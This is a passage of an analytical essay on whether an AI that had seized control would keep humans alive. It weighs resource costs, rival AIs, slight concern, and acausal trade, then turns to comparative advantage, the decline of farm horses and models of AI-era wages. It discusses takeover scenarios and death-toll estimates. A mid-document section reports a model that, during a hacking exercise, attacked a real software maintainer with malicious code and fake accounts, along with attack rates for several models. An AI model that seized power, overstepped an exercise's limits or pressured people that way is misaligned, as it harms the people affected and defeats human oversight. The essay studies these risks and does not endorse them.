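The living world is also a source of fuel. Plants, animals and microbes contain roughly 550 billion tons of carbon, and burning all of it would release about 2 × 10²² joules, as much energy as people now use in 35 years. That could matter a great deal to an AI just starting out, because *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on automated growth, identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. It would hardly matter later, because the AI could burn the living world only once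 and the same amount of energy reaches Earth as sunlight every day and a half.

So accommodating people takes a very large share of the AI's resources at first, but that share falls quickly. We can roughly estimate how much the AI loses in the long run from this early sacrifice. Binder notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Suppose an AI takes over the economy, automates it, and keeps supplying people with everything they consume today. At first it can reinvest only a fifth of its output, while an AI that let people die could reinvest all of it. But human consumption stays the same as the economy grows, so its share of output shrinks.

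The AI that spares people gives up four-fifths of its income at the start. With only a fifth as much to reinvest, it runs about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5) behind. At one doubling a year, that is a delay of 2.3 years, and the AI loses about one part in two billion of the reachable universe, and therefore of its eventual wealth. Its economy would have to double about every two weeks for the delay to be as short as Greenblatt's month.

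This simplified model assumes that the AI could turn everything people now consume into new machines. The AI could not do so right away, because clothing factories and restaurants are of little use for building robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the US economy would need several years to shift toward the heavy industry that grows fastest. An AI that seized everything would therefore gain less at first than the model suggests, so it would give up even less by sparing people.

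### Impatience and industrial races

What an AI gives up early on by leaving Earth habitable matters much more if it wants results soon. A patient AI cares as much about a galaxy it will reach in a billion years as about one it could have tomorrow. An AI that discounts the future by 3 percent a year, a rate governments often use to evaluate public projects, loses about 0.25 percent of the value of its plans by delaying them all a month. At that rate, anything it would have to wait a thousand years for is worth less than a trillionth of the same thing today, so it has little use for distant galaxies. Nearly everything it values lies in the near future, when Earth makes up a large part of what it owns.

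Much weaker impatience would also increase what an AI gives up by leaving Earth habitable. Greenblatt makes an exception to his estimate for an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of about 0.0012 percent a year is enough to produce a monthly loss of one part in a million. The estimates of a billionth and below therefore apply only to an AI with almost no preference for having things sooner.

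Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely. Seizing power takes time, and an impatient AI may have lost much of what it wanted by the end. It would care less about ruling the universe and might prefer a deal with humans that benefited it immediately.

An AI with a rival would lose more by sparing humans, even if it were perfectly patient. Suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding, each doubling its output every year, and they will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their output. If the first AI loses a month by sparing humans, the other will be about 6 percent larger from then on, and the first will end up with 48.6 percent of the universe instead of 50. That is almost 3 percent less than it would have had, and most of the difference goes to its rival.

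| | Cost of a one-month delay | Cost of a 2.3-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient AI with no rivals | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| AI that discounts the future by 3 percent a year | 0.25 percent | 7 percent |
| Patient AI with an equal rival | 3 percent | 67 percent |

An AI loses more than a billion times as much from a month's delay when it is in a race as when it is alone. If the larger AI could conquer the smaller one, the smaller one might lose everything by falling behind. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a similar case, in which two countries start out equal. If one reinvests all its output and the other only half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason that humanity would die after an AI takeover, since a few days' head start could win one of them a much larger share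 of the total.

If both AIs agreed to spare humans and wait a month, neither would fall behind the other, and each would again give up only one part in 60 billion. But each would need some assurance that the other was waiting, and one newcomer that refused to wait could undo the agreement. Binder expects human governments to have the same difficulty holding back automation. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, the factories would be built in a neighboring one. A pact between the United States and China would not be enough either, because any third country could still buy the robots or build its own.

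## Whether slight concern for humans would keep them alive

A patient AI with no rivals would give up less than a billionth of its eventual wealth by leaving Earth habitable. People who accept this estimate still disagree about whether the AI would do so. Some expect AIs to care about humans at least slightly and think even slight concern would be enough. Others doubt that AIs would care about humans at all, or that their concern would extend to the people now living.

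### Arnault's $77 and the forty-one stones

Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is about $77. In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he is that rich.

Yudkowsky was answering the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone, even if nobody had made them care about humans, because the solar system is so big. The analogy refutes that claim. An AI that leaves a gap in its solar collectors has slightly less energy for everything else, so it needs a reason to leave one, and the size of the solar system doesn't give it one. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make fewer than three billion of them, so any particular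 purchase would be very unlikely.

But the analogy does not show that an AI would have no concern for humans. Yudkowsky calls his point a narrow one and says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to. Yudkowsky argues separately that an AI wouldn't want to spare humans.

The analogy is unreliable as a forecast, because Arnault has a reason to refuse that an AI would lack. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, whereas an AI would have only one humanity to provide for. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raised the Arnault analogy, and the reply was roughly that billionaires can't afford to solve every problem of a given kind, but humanity as a whole is conspicuous and would take few resources to preserve. The same reader had mentioned that Jeff Bezos recovered Apollo 11's rocket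 engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian, an example of how rich people sometimes pay for things that bring them no return, though they choose which things.

The example of the forty-one stones in *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point as the $77. Yudkowsky and Soares joke in a footnote that some readers might start such a pile at home just to spite them. The joke somewhat helps their opponents, since it shows that even a weak reason can be enough when acting on it takes almost no effort.

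### Christiano and Soares on caring a little

Christiano argued in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that if killing everyone would gain the AI only a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

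He also thinks that AIs will acquire their preferences through a messy process in which the civilization that built them plays a large part. He could accept odds as low as 50 percent that an AI would care about humans a little, but not 10 percent. Even so, he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 percent, mostly because there might be fighting or the AI might have other preferences that conflict with human survival.

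Soares had set out only to explain why an AI with no concern for humans at all would kill them. He argued that it would want their resources and would also worry that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. This ability, the one form of leverage humans might keep, would therefore give the AI a reason to get rid of them. Another participant replied that the AI could easily provide several superintelligent police officers for every human.

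Soares's only comment on slight concern for humans was that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He meant concern that would last as the AI became more capable and reflected on its own goals.

Soares's replies to Christiano suggest that a little concern for humans is almost as hard to produce as a lot because the difficulty lies in what the AI cares about, rather than how much it cares. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But an AI that could rearrange matter as it liked would look for whatever best satisfied that preference, and this would probably not be the people already alive. He compared it to humans who decide to preserve nature and then change it deeply, to stop wild animals from suffering or to suit their own taste.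 The AI would end up with an improved copy of humanity, which Soares counts as killing the originals.

The two men disagree less about whether an AI would have any interest in humans than about whether that interest would protect living people. One reader of the essay described a kind of concern that would protect them. An AI might respect the boundaries of other beings, much as a considerate person leaves the neighbors alone because they are already there. Such an AI wouldn't want to make humans, so it would have no use for copies of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that most people probably wouldn't want a civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out if letting it live were perfectly safe and took almost no resources, and that AIs that learn from human writing might pick up the same attitude.

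This seems the most promising version of Christiano's case, because it doesn't require anyone to specify what a good human life is. But the AI must keep the attitude once it can revise its own goals, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to arrange that. An AI that learns from human writing also learns from its record of how people have treated weaker peoples and other species, which is less reassuring.

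### Greenblatt's estimate

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and tries to estimate how many people would die. He warns that the notes are speculative and took little effort.

He starts with people who die because the AI's industry destroys their habitat. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. This makes the chance that the motive exists and is enough about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8). He then adjusts slightly for a perhaps 30 percent chance that the motive is large (more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about), which lowers the 20 percent to about 15, and for the possibility that some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including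 a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

People could also die because an AI wants them dead or drastically altered, or because killing them helps it gain or keep power.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people, if expansion doesn't cause extinction |

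The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

Greenblatt's 85 percent chance that an AI has some motive to spare people matters most for his estimate of extinction. He holds that an AI with full power and no such motive would kill everyone, and his 15 percent chance of extinction from industry equals the 15 percent chance that the AI has no such motive. If these are the same cases, the other 85 percent must account for the remaining 10 percentage points of extinction risk and 35 points of expected deaths. An AI with some motive to spare people would then cause extinction about 12 percent of the time and kill about 41 percent of people on average. With those two figures held fixed, one can recalculate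 his totals for starting assumptions other than 85 percent.

| Chance that the AI has some motive to spare humans | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 41% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 12.5% | 89% | 93% |

In the top row, two people in five die even though the AI is certain to have some motive to spare humans. A slight motive can stop an AI from destroying people's habitat when it would gain almost nothing by doing so. Greenblatt doubts that it would do much to stop an AI from killing people to win a war, because the AI would have far more at stake than a billionth of its resources. Whether humans go extinct depends mainly on whether the AI has any motive to spare them, while the other deaths depend mostly on how the takeover goes.

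The bottom row is close to the view of a commenter on the notes, who put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter gave only about 1 percent to concern acquired in training, and most of the rest to dealings with aliens. The commenter argued that anyone who managed to instill real concern for humans would probably have aligned the AI well enough to prevent the takeover. A botched attempt would more likely produce an AI that runs crude simulations of humans praising its work all day.

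This argument seems too strong if concern can arise by accident. Christiano argued that an AI with many jumbled preferences might have a kind one that nobody put there. But the commenter is right that if AIs have taken over, efforts to make them care about humans have probably gone badly, so we should expect them to be less kind than AIs in general.

John Clark Levin, in another response to Greenblatt, expects either few deaths or extinction. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a few in something like a zoo, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Billions could die while billions survived only if the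 AI cared enough to spare the survivors but too little to prevent the other deaths. He compares this split between extremes to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a few kill a middling share.

Levin estimates that a takeover would kill 89 percent of humanity in expectation. His other figures give the same result, (29 + 4) / 37, if all outcomes with few deaths are counted as having no takeover and the in-between outcomes kill half of humanity on average. But that leaves out AIs that seize power and let nearly everyone live, which is the possibility most in dispute. His argument about resistance is also most convincing for an AI that humans could still hurt. An AI so far ahead that resistance was hopeless would have much less reason to respond with extermination.

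### What counts as slight

If an AI cares slightly about humans, that could mean it would devote a small share of its resources to them, or that it places a small value on each life. The difference is enormous when the AI stands to gain billions of galaxies.

The commenter who allowed 10 to 15 percent imagined an AI that values a human life at a thousandth of a star. It would value all eight billion people at 8 million stars. The expansion of the universe puts nearly 10,000 stars out of reach every second, so the AI would lose 8 million stars if it were delayed by about a quarter of an hour. If sparing humans delayed it by a month, it would lose some 25 billion stars, and it would have to value each person at about three stars to accept that.

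An AI that values every additional star equally would therefore need to care about people a great deal before it gave up a sixty-billionth of the universe for them. An AI that sets aside small shares of its wealth for minor purposes, as many people do with their incomes, would easily make the same sacrifice. Greenblatt has the second kind of concern in mind. He notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is surely true of people, but an AI trained to maximize something might not share their reluctance.

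A preference can also be strong enough in principle and still have no effect. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never pursue very minor aims well when those aims are unrelated to their other work, even if they need very few resources, because organizing the effort can take more than the aim is worth. He thinks an AI that was already running a vast industrial expansion might manage better. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly about humans, know that it did, and never act on it. His 20 percent includes this possibility, along with impatience and races between AIs.

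### Preferences that humans would hate

If keeping humans alive takes few resources, an AI can more easily satisfy any preference it has about them, including a cruel one. An AI with jumbled values that could include a trace of kindness toward weaker beings could also include a trace of pleasure in controlling them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote to their answer about the stones that an AI with preferences involving humans probably wouldn't turn out well for people.

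Greenblatt takes seriously, but gives little weight to, the possibility that an AI would want humans in some particular condition, for instance with their brains rewired to approve of everything it does. He counts that as death. An AI might want this because humans feature heavily in its training. He also mentions that AIs might harm humans to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, which could be worse than death. But he suspects that an AI would, on reflection, drop such specific wishes about the people who happen to be alive. Christiano doubts that models would learn much spite, because they gain little from it during training.

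Greenblatt's argument from reflection poses a problem for his own optimism, because an AI that would outgrow an odd wish to alter living people might also outgrow an odd wish to preserve them. He needs a reason to expect kindness to survive reflection better than cruelty does. One possible reason is that an AI could endorse respect for existing beings as a general principle, whereas a fixation on altering humans looks more like an accident of training.

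### Payment from other civilizations

Greenblatt's 85 percent includes cases in which the AI has no concern for humans but a third party, with leverage that humans lack, rewards it for sparing them. He has guessed that such trade accounts for about 60 percent of his confidence that an AI would have a motive to spare humans, and the AI's own concern for 40 percent.

In the simplest version of the trade argument, the AI spreads through space and eventually meets aliens, some of whom would give it something in exchange for humans being alive. A stranger version is acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate work out what the others would want and do each other favors, each expecting the others to reason the same way. The AI's trading partners could then be aliens it can never reach, or humans in other branches of the quantum multiverse who kept control of their AIs.

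Christiano adds that a civilization might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that had just taken over might then wonder whether it was in such a simulation. If the reward for kindness were a thousandth of a universe and sparing humans would use up a billionth of one, kindness would be the better choice for an AI that put the chance of being in such a test above about one in a million.

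Because keeping humans alive would take so few resources, even far-fetched possibilities matter, but they may still be false. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that aliens would have to want these particular humans to survive, and to want it more than a trillion happy beings somewhere else. Humans in other branches might be too few to offer much. Greenblatt concedes that most of those who could compensate the AI may have better uses for their resources, though he thinks a tiny fraction of them could be enough. He also concedes that the AI would have to find at least some of this reasoning persuasive. Soares is not persuaded, and dismisses as "mumbojumbo" one form of it, in which an AI treats its own cooperation as evidence that similar minds elsewhere will cooperate too.

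Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. But he points out that people who ask whether an AI would leave humanity alone are not usually hoping to end up in an alien zoo. If the aliens wanted only the records, the prospect of a sale would give the AI no reason to keep anyone alive in the meantime, and most people would consider waking up in the zoo much worse than the life they had before.

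### Attacks by Claude Mythos 5

Current AI models offer some evidence on whether an AI that can recognize harm to people will avoid causing it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and AISI had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world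 harm.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack by restarting the task in a simulated environment just before the model submitted the code. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

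An explicit prohibition worked much better than information about the victim. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, because the model's invalid arguments about the maintainer always favored the conclusion that they were simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

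| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but OpenAI's attacked more with each release. Anthropic's improvement is hard to interpret because its newer models more often suspected an alignment test, and models that suspected one generally held back. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

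An AI's suspicion that it was in a simulation would protect humans only if the AI also believed that whoever ran the simulation was rewarding kindness. Mythos 5 used the idea that its victim was simulated to justify attacking, while models that suspected an alignment test usually refrained.

We can conclude very little about a superintelligence from these experiments. They covered only hacking exercises, and the researchers have only indirect evidence for their guess that training too heavily rewarded finishing the task. To spare the maintainer, the model also had to give up a possible way of getting the only thing it had been told to get. A superintelligence that could spare humanity with a billionth of its resources would face a much easier choice, and it might have very different goals. Still, Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers, which is a reason not to infer slight concern from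 what a model says about harming people.

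## Working horses and the limits of comparative advantage

An AI that felt no concern for humans might still leave them alone because it found them useful. The theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817, seems to support this hope. It holds that two producers can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, so a superintelligence and a human should have something to offer each other. But working horses had something to offer farmers who owned tractors, and the number of farm horses and mules in the United States still fell by about nine-tenths between 1918 and 1960.

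### Why both sides gain from trade

Suppose a villager can produce 1 unit of grain or 1 unit of salt in a day, while a newcomer can produce 12 units of grain or 6 of salt. The newcomer is better at both, but he gives up 2 units of grain for every unit of salt he makes, while the villager gives up only 1. If they trade 1.5 units of grain for each unit of salt, the villager can spend the day making salt and end up with half a unit more grain than she could have grown. The newcomer also gains half a unit of grain, because he gives up 1.5 units to get the salt instead of the 2 he would give up to make it.

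To prove this in general, let *a* be the grain that the villager gives up to make a unit of salt, and *b* the grain that the newcomer gives up. If *a* is less than *b*, the villager can sell salt to the newcomer at any price *p* between the two. The villager then gains *p* − *a* and the newcomer gains *b* − *p*, both of which are above zero. If *a* is greater than *b*, they trade in the other direction. They have nothing to gain only if *a* and *b* are equal.

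The proof doesn't depend on how much either can make in a day. If the newcomer became ten times as productive at both tasks, he would still give up 2 units of grain for each unit of salt he made, and would still gain half a unit of grain by buying it from the villager instead.

### When clearing the land pays more

Suppose the villager also needs 0.8 units of grain a day to eat and a plot of land to live and work on. If the newcomers used the plot themselves, it would yield them *r* units of grain a day, net of labor.

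They will never pay more than 2 units for her daily salt, because they can make it themselves for that. If she rents the plot at its full value, *r*, she has at most 2 − *r* left. Owning the plot doesn't help her if the newcomers can drive her off without a fight. They will let her stay only if buying her salt gains them at least *r*, so again she can get no more than 2 − *r*.

| What the plot would yield the newcomers (*r*) | Most she can get if she owns it securely | Most she can get if she rents it or can't defend it |
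|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | Nothing |

Before the newcomers came, she grew 1 unit a day. In the top row, she can do better than that even as a tenant. In the middle row, a tenant has enough to live on but is worse off than before. Once *r* passes 1.2, a tenant can't pay for both land and food, and newcomers who can take the plot do better by clearing it. A secure owner in the bottom row stops making salt and leases out the plot for 3 units, which is more than she ever earned by working. A rise in the value of land can therefore make an owner richer while leaving a tenant unable to live on what she earns, and it can give a stronger neighbor more reason to steal the land.

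Technical progress can move the villager from the top row to the bottom. If the newcomers become ten times as productive, including in what they get from the land, *r* rises from 0.3 to 3, while her salt is still worth only 2 units of grain to them.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies similar reasoning to energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades the AI one video for two hamburgers, both save energy. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on one. According to the essay, an AI trading with someone who makes a hundred videos a day would try to seize that person's energy even if it had only a one in fifty thousand chance of success.

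This leaves out the trade that the AI would lose if it failed. A hundred swaps save it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while a successful seizure would bring it enough for 50,000 videos. If it would lose only that day's trade by failing, a seizure would be worth attempting with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, which is still not much protection. Countries often trade with weaker neighbors instead of conquering them, but the essay notes that most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to take over and rebuild.

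Comparative advantage therefore does not guarantee a living wage, because the weaker producer's earnings may not cover food and rent. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that the stronger party will prefer trade to seizure, since the land may be worth more to it than the salt. The weaker party may also die out without anyone attacking it. If the villagers earn enough to feed themselves but not enough to raise children, the village will be empty within a lifetime.

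### What happened to American horses and mules

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created work for horses. American farms had 4.3 million horses in 1850 and 19.8 million in 1910, according to the US Department of Agriculture's statistical bulletin *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925). In an interview for the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein said that railroads replaced horses on long journeys but greatly increased demand for them on short ones, since people and freight still had to get to and from the trains. Some people had predicted that canals, railroads or even bicycles would make horses obsolete, and for decades they were wrong. But by about 1920, machines could do almost anything a horse could do, and economic growth no longer created more work for horses.

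The number of horses and mules is often said to have fallen from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Agricultural statistics roughly confirm this, though they put the peak on farms slightly later, at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, *Reshaping the Landscape*, 2001). The decline came sooner in cities. USDA counted 3.2 million horses off farms in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920.

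The animal counts for 1920 to 1950 in this table come from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), and the other figures come from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

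Feeding these animals took a lot of land. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that a grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. In 1915, horses and mules on and off farms consumed the output of 93 million acres of cropland, and those on farms also grazed roughly 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres of crops. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fiber for people, and most of the pasture to raise dairy and beef cattle, which supplied milk and meat that tractors couldn't. By 1944, tractors were also saving farmers 760 million hours a year of looking after animals.

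Horses lost their work gradually. Early tractors were good for plowing but useless for weeding between rows of growing crops, and the first general-purpose model that could do both appeared only in 1924. The price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors had freed so much land. Horses therefore remained competitive for a while, much as workers might keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. In 1940 almost a fifth of farms had both tractors and working animals.

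Csorba reports that in 1956 farmers still used horse-drawn machines on about 12 percent of the land they planted with corn and cotton planters. But two-thirds of the farms that used working animals did so on fewer than ten days a year, and the animals had to be fed year-round.

The population fell mainly because breeders stopped replacing old animals. Olmstead and Rhode calculated the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. When that ratio fell permanently by 10 percent, the number of foals relative to the whole herd fell by about 7 to 9 percent. According to the USDA's 1931 yearbook, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population. The average working animal was about nine years old in 1923 and more than twelve and a half by 1935.

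Most of the horses probably didn't go to the glue factory, despite the common saying that they did. Csorba's yearly figures show that the herd shrank by 11.4 million between 1940 and 1958, while federally inspected plants slaughtered 3.4 million animals, equal to 30 percent of the decline. The yearly figure was 6 percent in 1940 and 49 percent in 1956. Most of the meat became dog and cat food. The plants' share of all deaths was lower, because foals were still being born and so more animals died than the decline shows. Uninspected slaughterhouses may have killed some of the others, but many horses seem to have lived out their lives.

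Some horses survived because people liked them. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, nearly all kept for recreation. That was about a fifth of the number of horses and mules it had in 1910. Lowenstein observes that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep using so much land to feed them. This is some evidence that slight concern can keep a species alive after it stops being useful, but here that concern preserved only a fraction of the population.

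### Smith's case for well-paid jobs

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. His main reason is that AI needs computing power and people don't. Computing power will always be finite, and its owners will put it to the most valuable uses first.

He imagines an amount of computing power that could provide either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times as good at it.

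Some readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that more AI would make society richer, so demand for AI's best uses would keep growing and the cost of diverting AI to anything else would rise without limit.

That depends on demand keeping up with supply. Suppose computing became so plentiful that the same amount cost only $100. An AI appointment would then cost $100, and a human appointment worth a fifth as much could sell for at most $20. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage, but her pay would have fallen by nine-tenths.

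An article on Econlib argues that physics will keep computing scarce. Transistor gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometers apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometers wide, which the article says leaves room for only a 140-fold improvement in density. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, so if transistors shrank that much in both directions, a chip could hold about 20,000 times as many. Manufacturers could also make more chips.

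Smith makes an exception for energy, which both people and AI need. If more energy were all it took to make more computing power, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or even food. People now use about 2,500 watts each on average. If energy were the only limit on AI, and an AI could do someone's job on 250 watts, that person's work would be worth at most a tenth of the energy they use now.

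He doubts this will happen, because chips have bottlenecks of their own. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have barely changed. He also expects governments to step in before people starve.

Smith thinks horses were replaced mainly because they took up city land and human time, rather than because of the food they needed. Time was certainly important, but most horses lived on farms rather than in cities, and the 93 million acres of feed crops suggest that food mattered more than he thinks.

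When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he emphasized the exception more. He wrote that the real economic danger is that AI will use so much land and energy that too little remains for people, and he called for laws to stop data centers from doing this. Such laws could protect people for as long as people can enforce them.

### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if computers could do all economically valuable work and computing power kept growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy or advancing science. Other work is "supplementary", and might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. He proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still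 do some of it alongside them, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

Restrepo explains that if AIs specialized in some essential tasks and people in others, as one might expect from Ricardo, the economy would produce ever more of what AIs made but only a fixed amount of what people made. To keep growing, it would have to use computers for the human tasks as well.

Wages then approach the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If replacing someone takes *c* units of computing, and one more unit of computing would add *A* to the economy's output, that person earns *A* × *c*. An employer would not pay more, because a computer could do the job for that amount. Work that only humans do pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise employers would automate it.

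According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In the paper, he more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated. Work that escapes automation for this reason won't pay well, because employers leave it to people only while people are cheaper than computing.

Restrepo's basic model partly supports Smith. The value of computing doesn't fall to zero as computing becomes abundant, though it doesn't rise without limit either, since *A* settles at a constant. In a version of the model where AI does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages keep rising with technology, but more slowly than the economy as a whole.

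In both versions, labor's share of total income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the top of that range would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the world's computing power, and labor's share of income could be no larger than that fraction.

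Workers could still live well on a small share of an enormous economy. Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, though some individuals could earn less. He imagines sending some of them to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to. If they were worth less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must be worth at least as much where they are.

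The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that if land and energy are scarce too, the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He argues that total income from labor, land and other such resources would still rise, and that people own the land. These owners would be in the position of the secure owner in the salt example. Horses owned no land, so they could not have set up a zone without tractors.

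Even well-paid workers might have no leverage. Ricardo's theory doesn't require both trading partners to specialize, and Restrepo notes that a large enough partner will make both goods and set their relative price. In the salt example, a large enough population of newcomers would make salt as well as grain, and competition among them would raise the price of the villager's salt to 2 units of grain. She would capture the whole gain from trade, but the newcomers would lose nothing if she disappeared. Likewise, if a worker earns exactly what it would cost to replace them, nobody else is worse off when they stop working. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world of fully capable AI "we would not be missed."

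In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal treatment of whether a superintelligence would trade with humans. Restrepo shows why such trade could continue indefinitely, but in his model the gains would give a superintelligence hardly any reason to protect its trading partners.

### Work that is hard to automate

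One reply to Restrepo is that some physical work may require too much computing for machines to take it over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, often take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. In his numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work.

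The example gives mental and physical work equal weight in the economy and assumes computing grows by about 22 percent a year. Computers take over mental work after about 12 years, and labor's share of income falls to one-half. It stays there until computers take over physical work too, after about 92 years, and then drops to zero. If computing doubled every year instead, the two changes would come after about 3 and 27 years.

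Bara presents this as relaxing an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo's model already allows different costs. It does rule out tasks that no amount of computing could do. Bara's conclusion that labor could keep a substantial share forever requires either an essential task of that kind or a limit on total computing. A task that machines could never do is hard to imagine, since human bodies already do all of this work on about 100 watts. A limit on computing is more plausible, but it would have to be low enough to prevent full automation.

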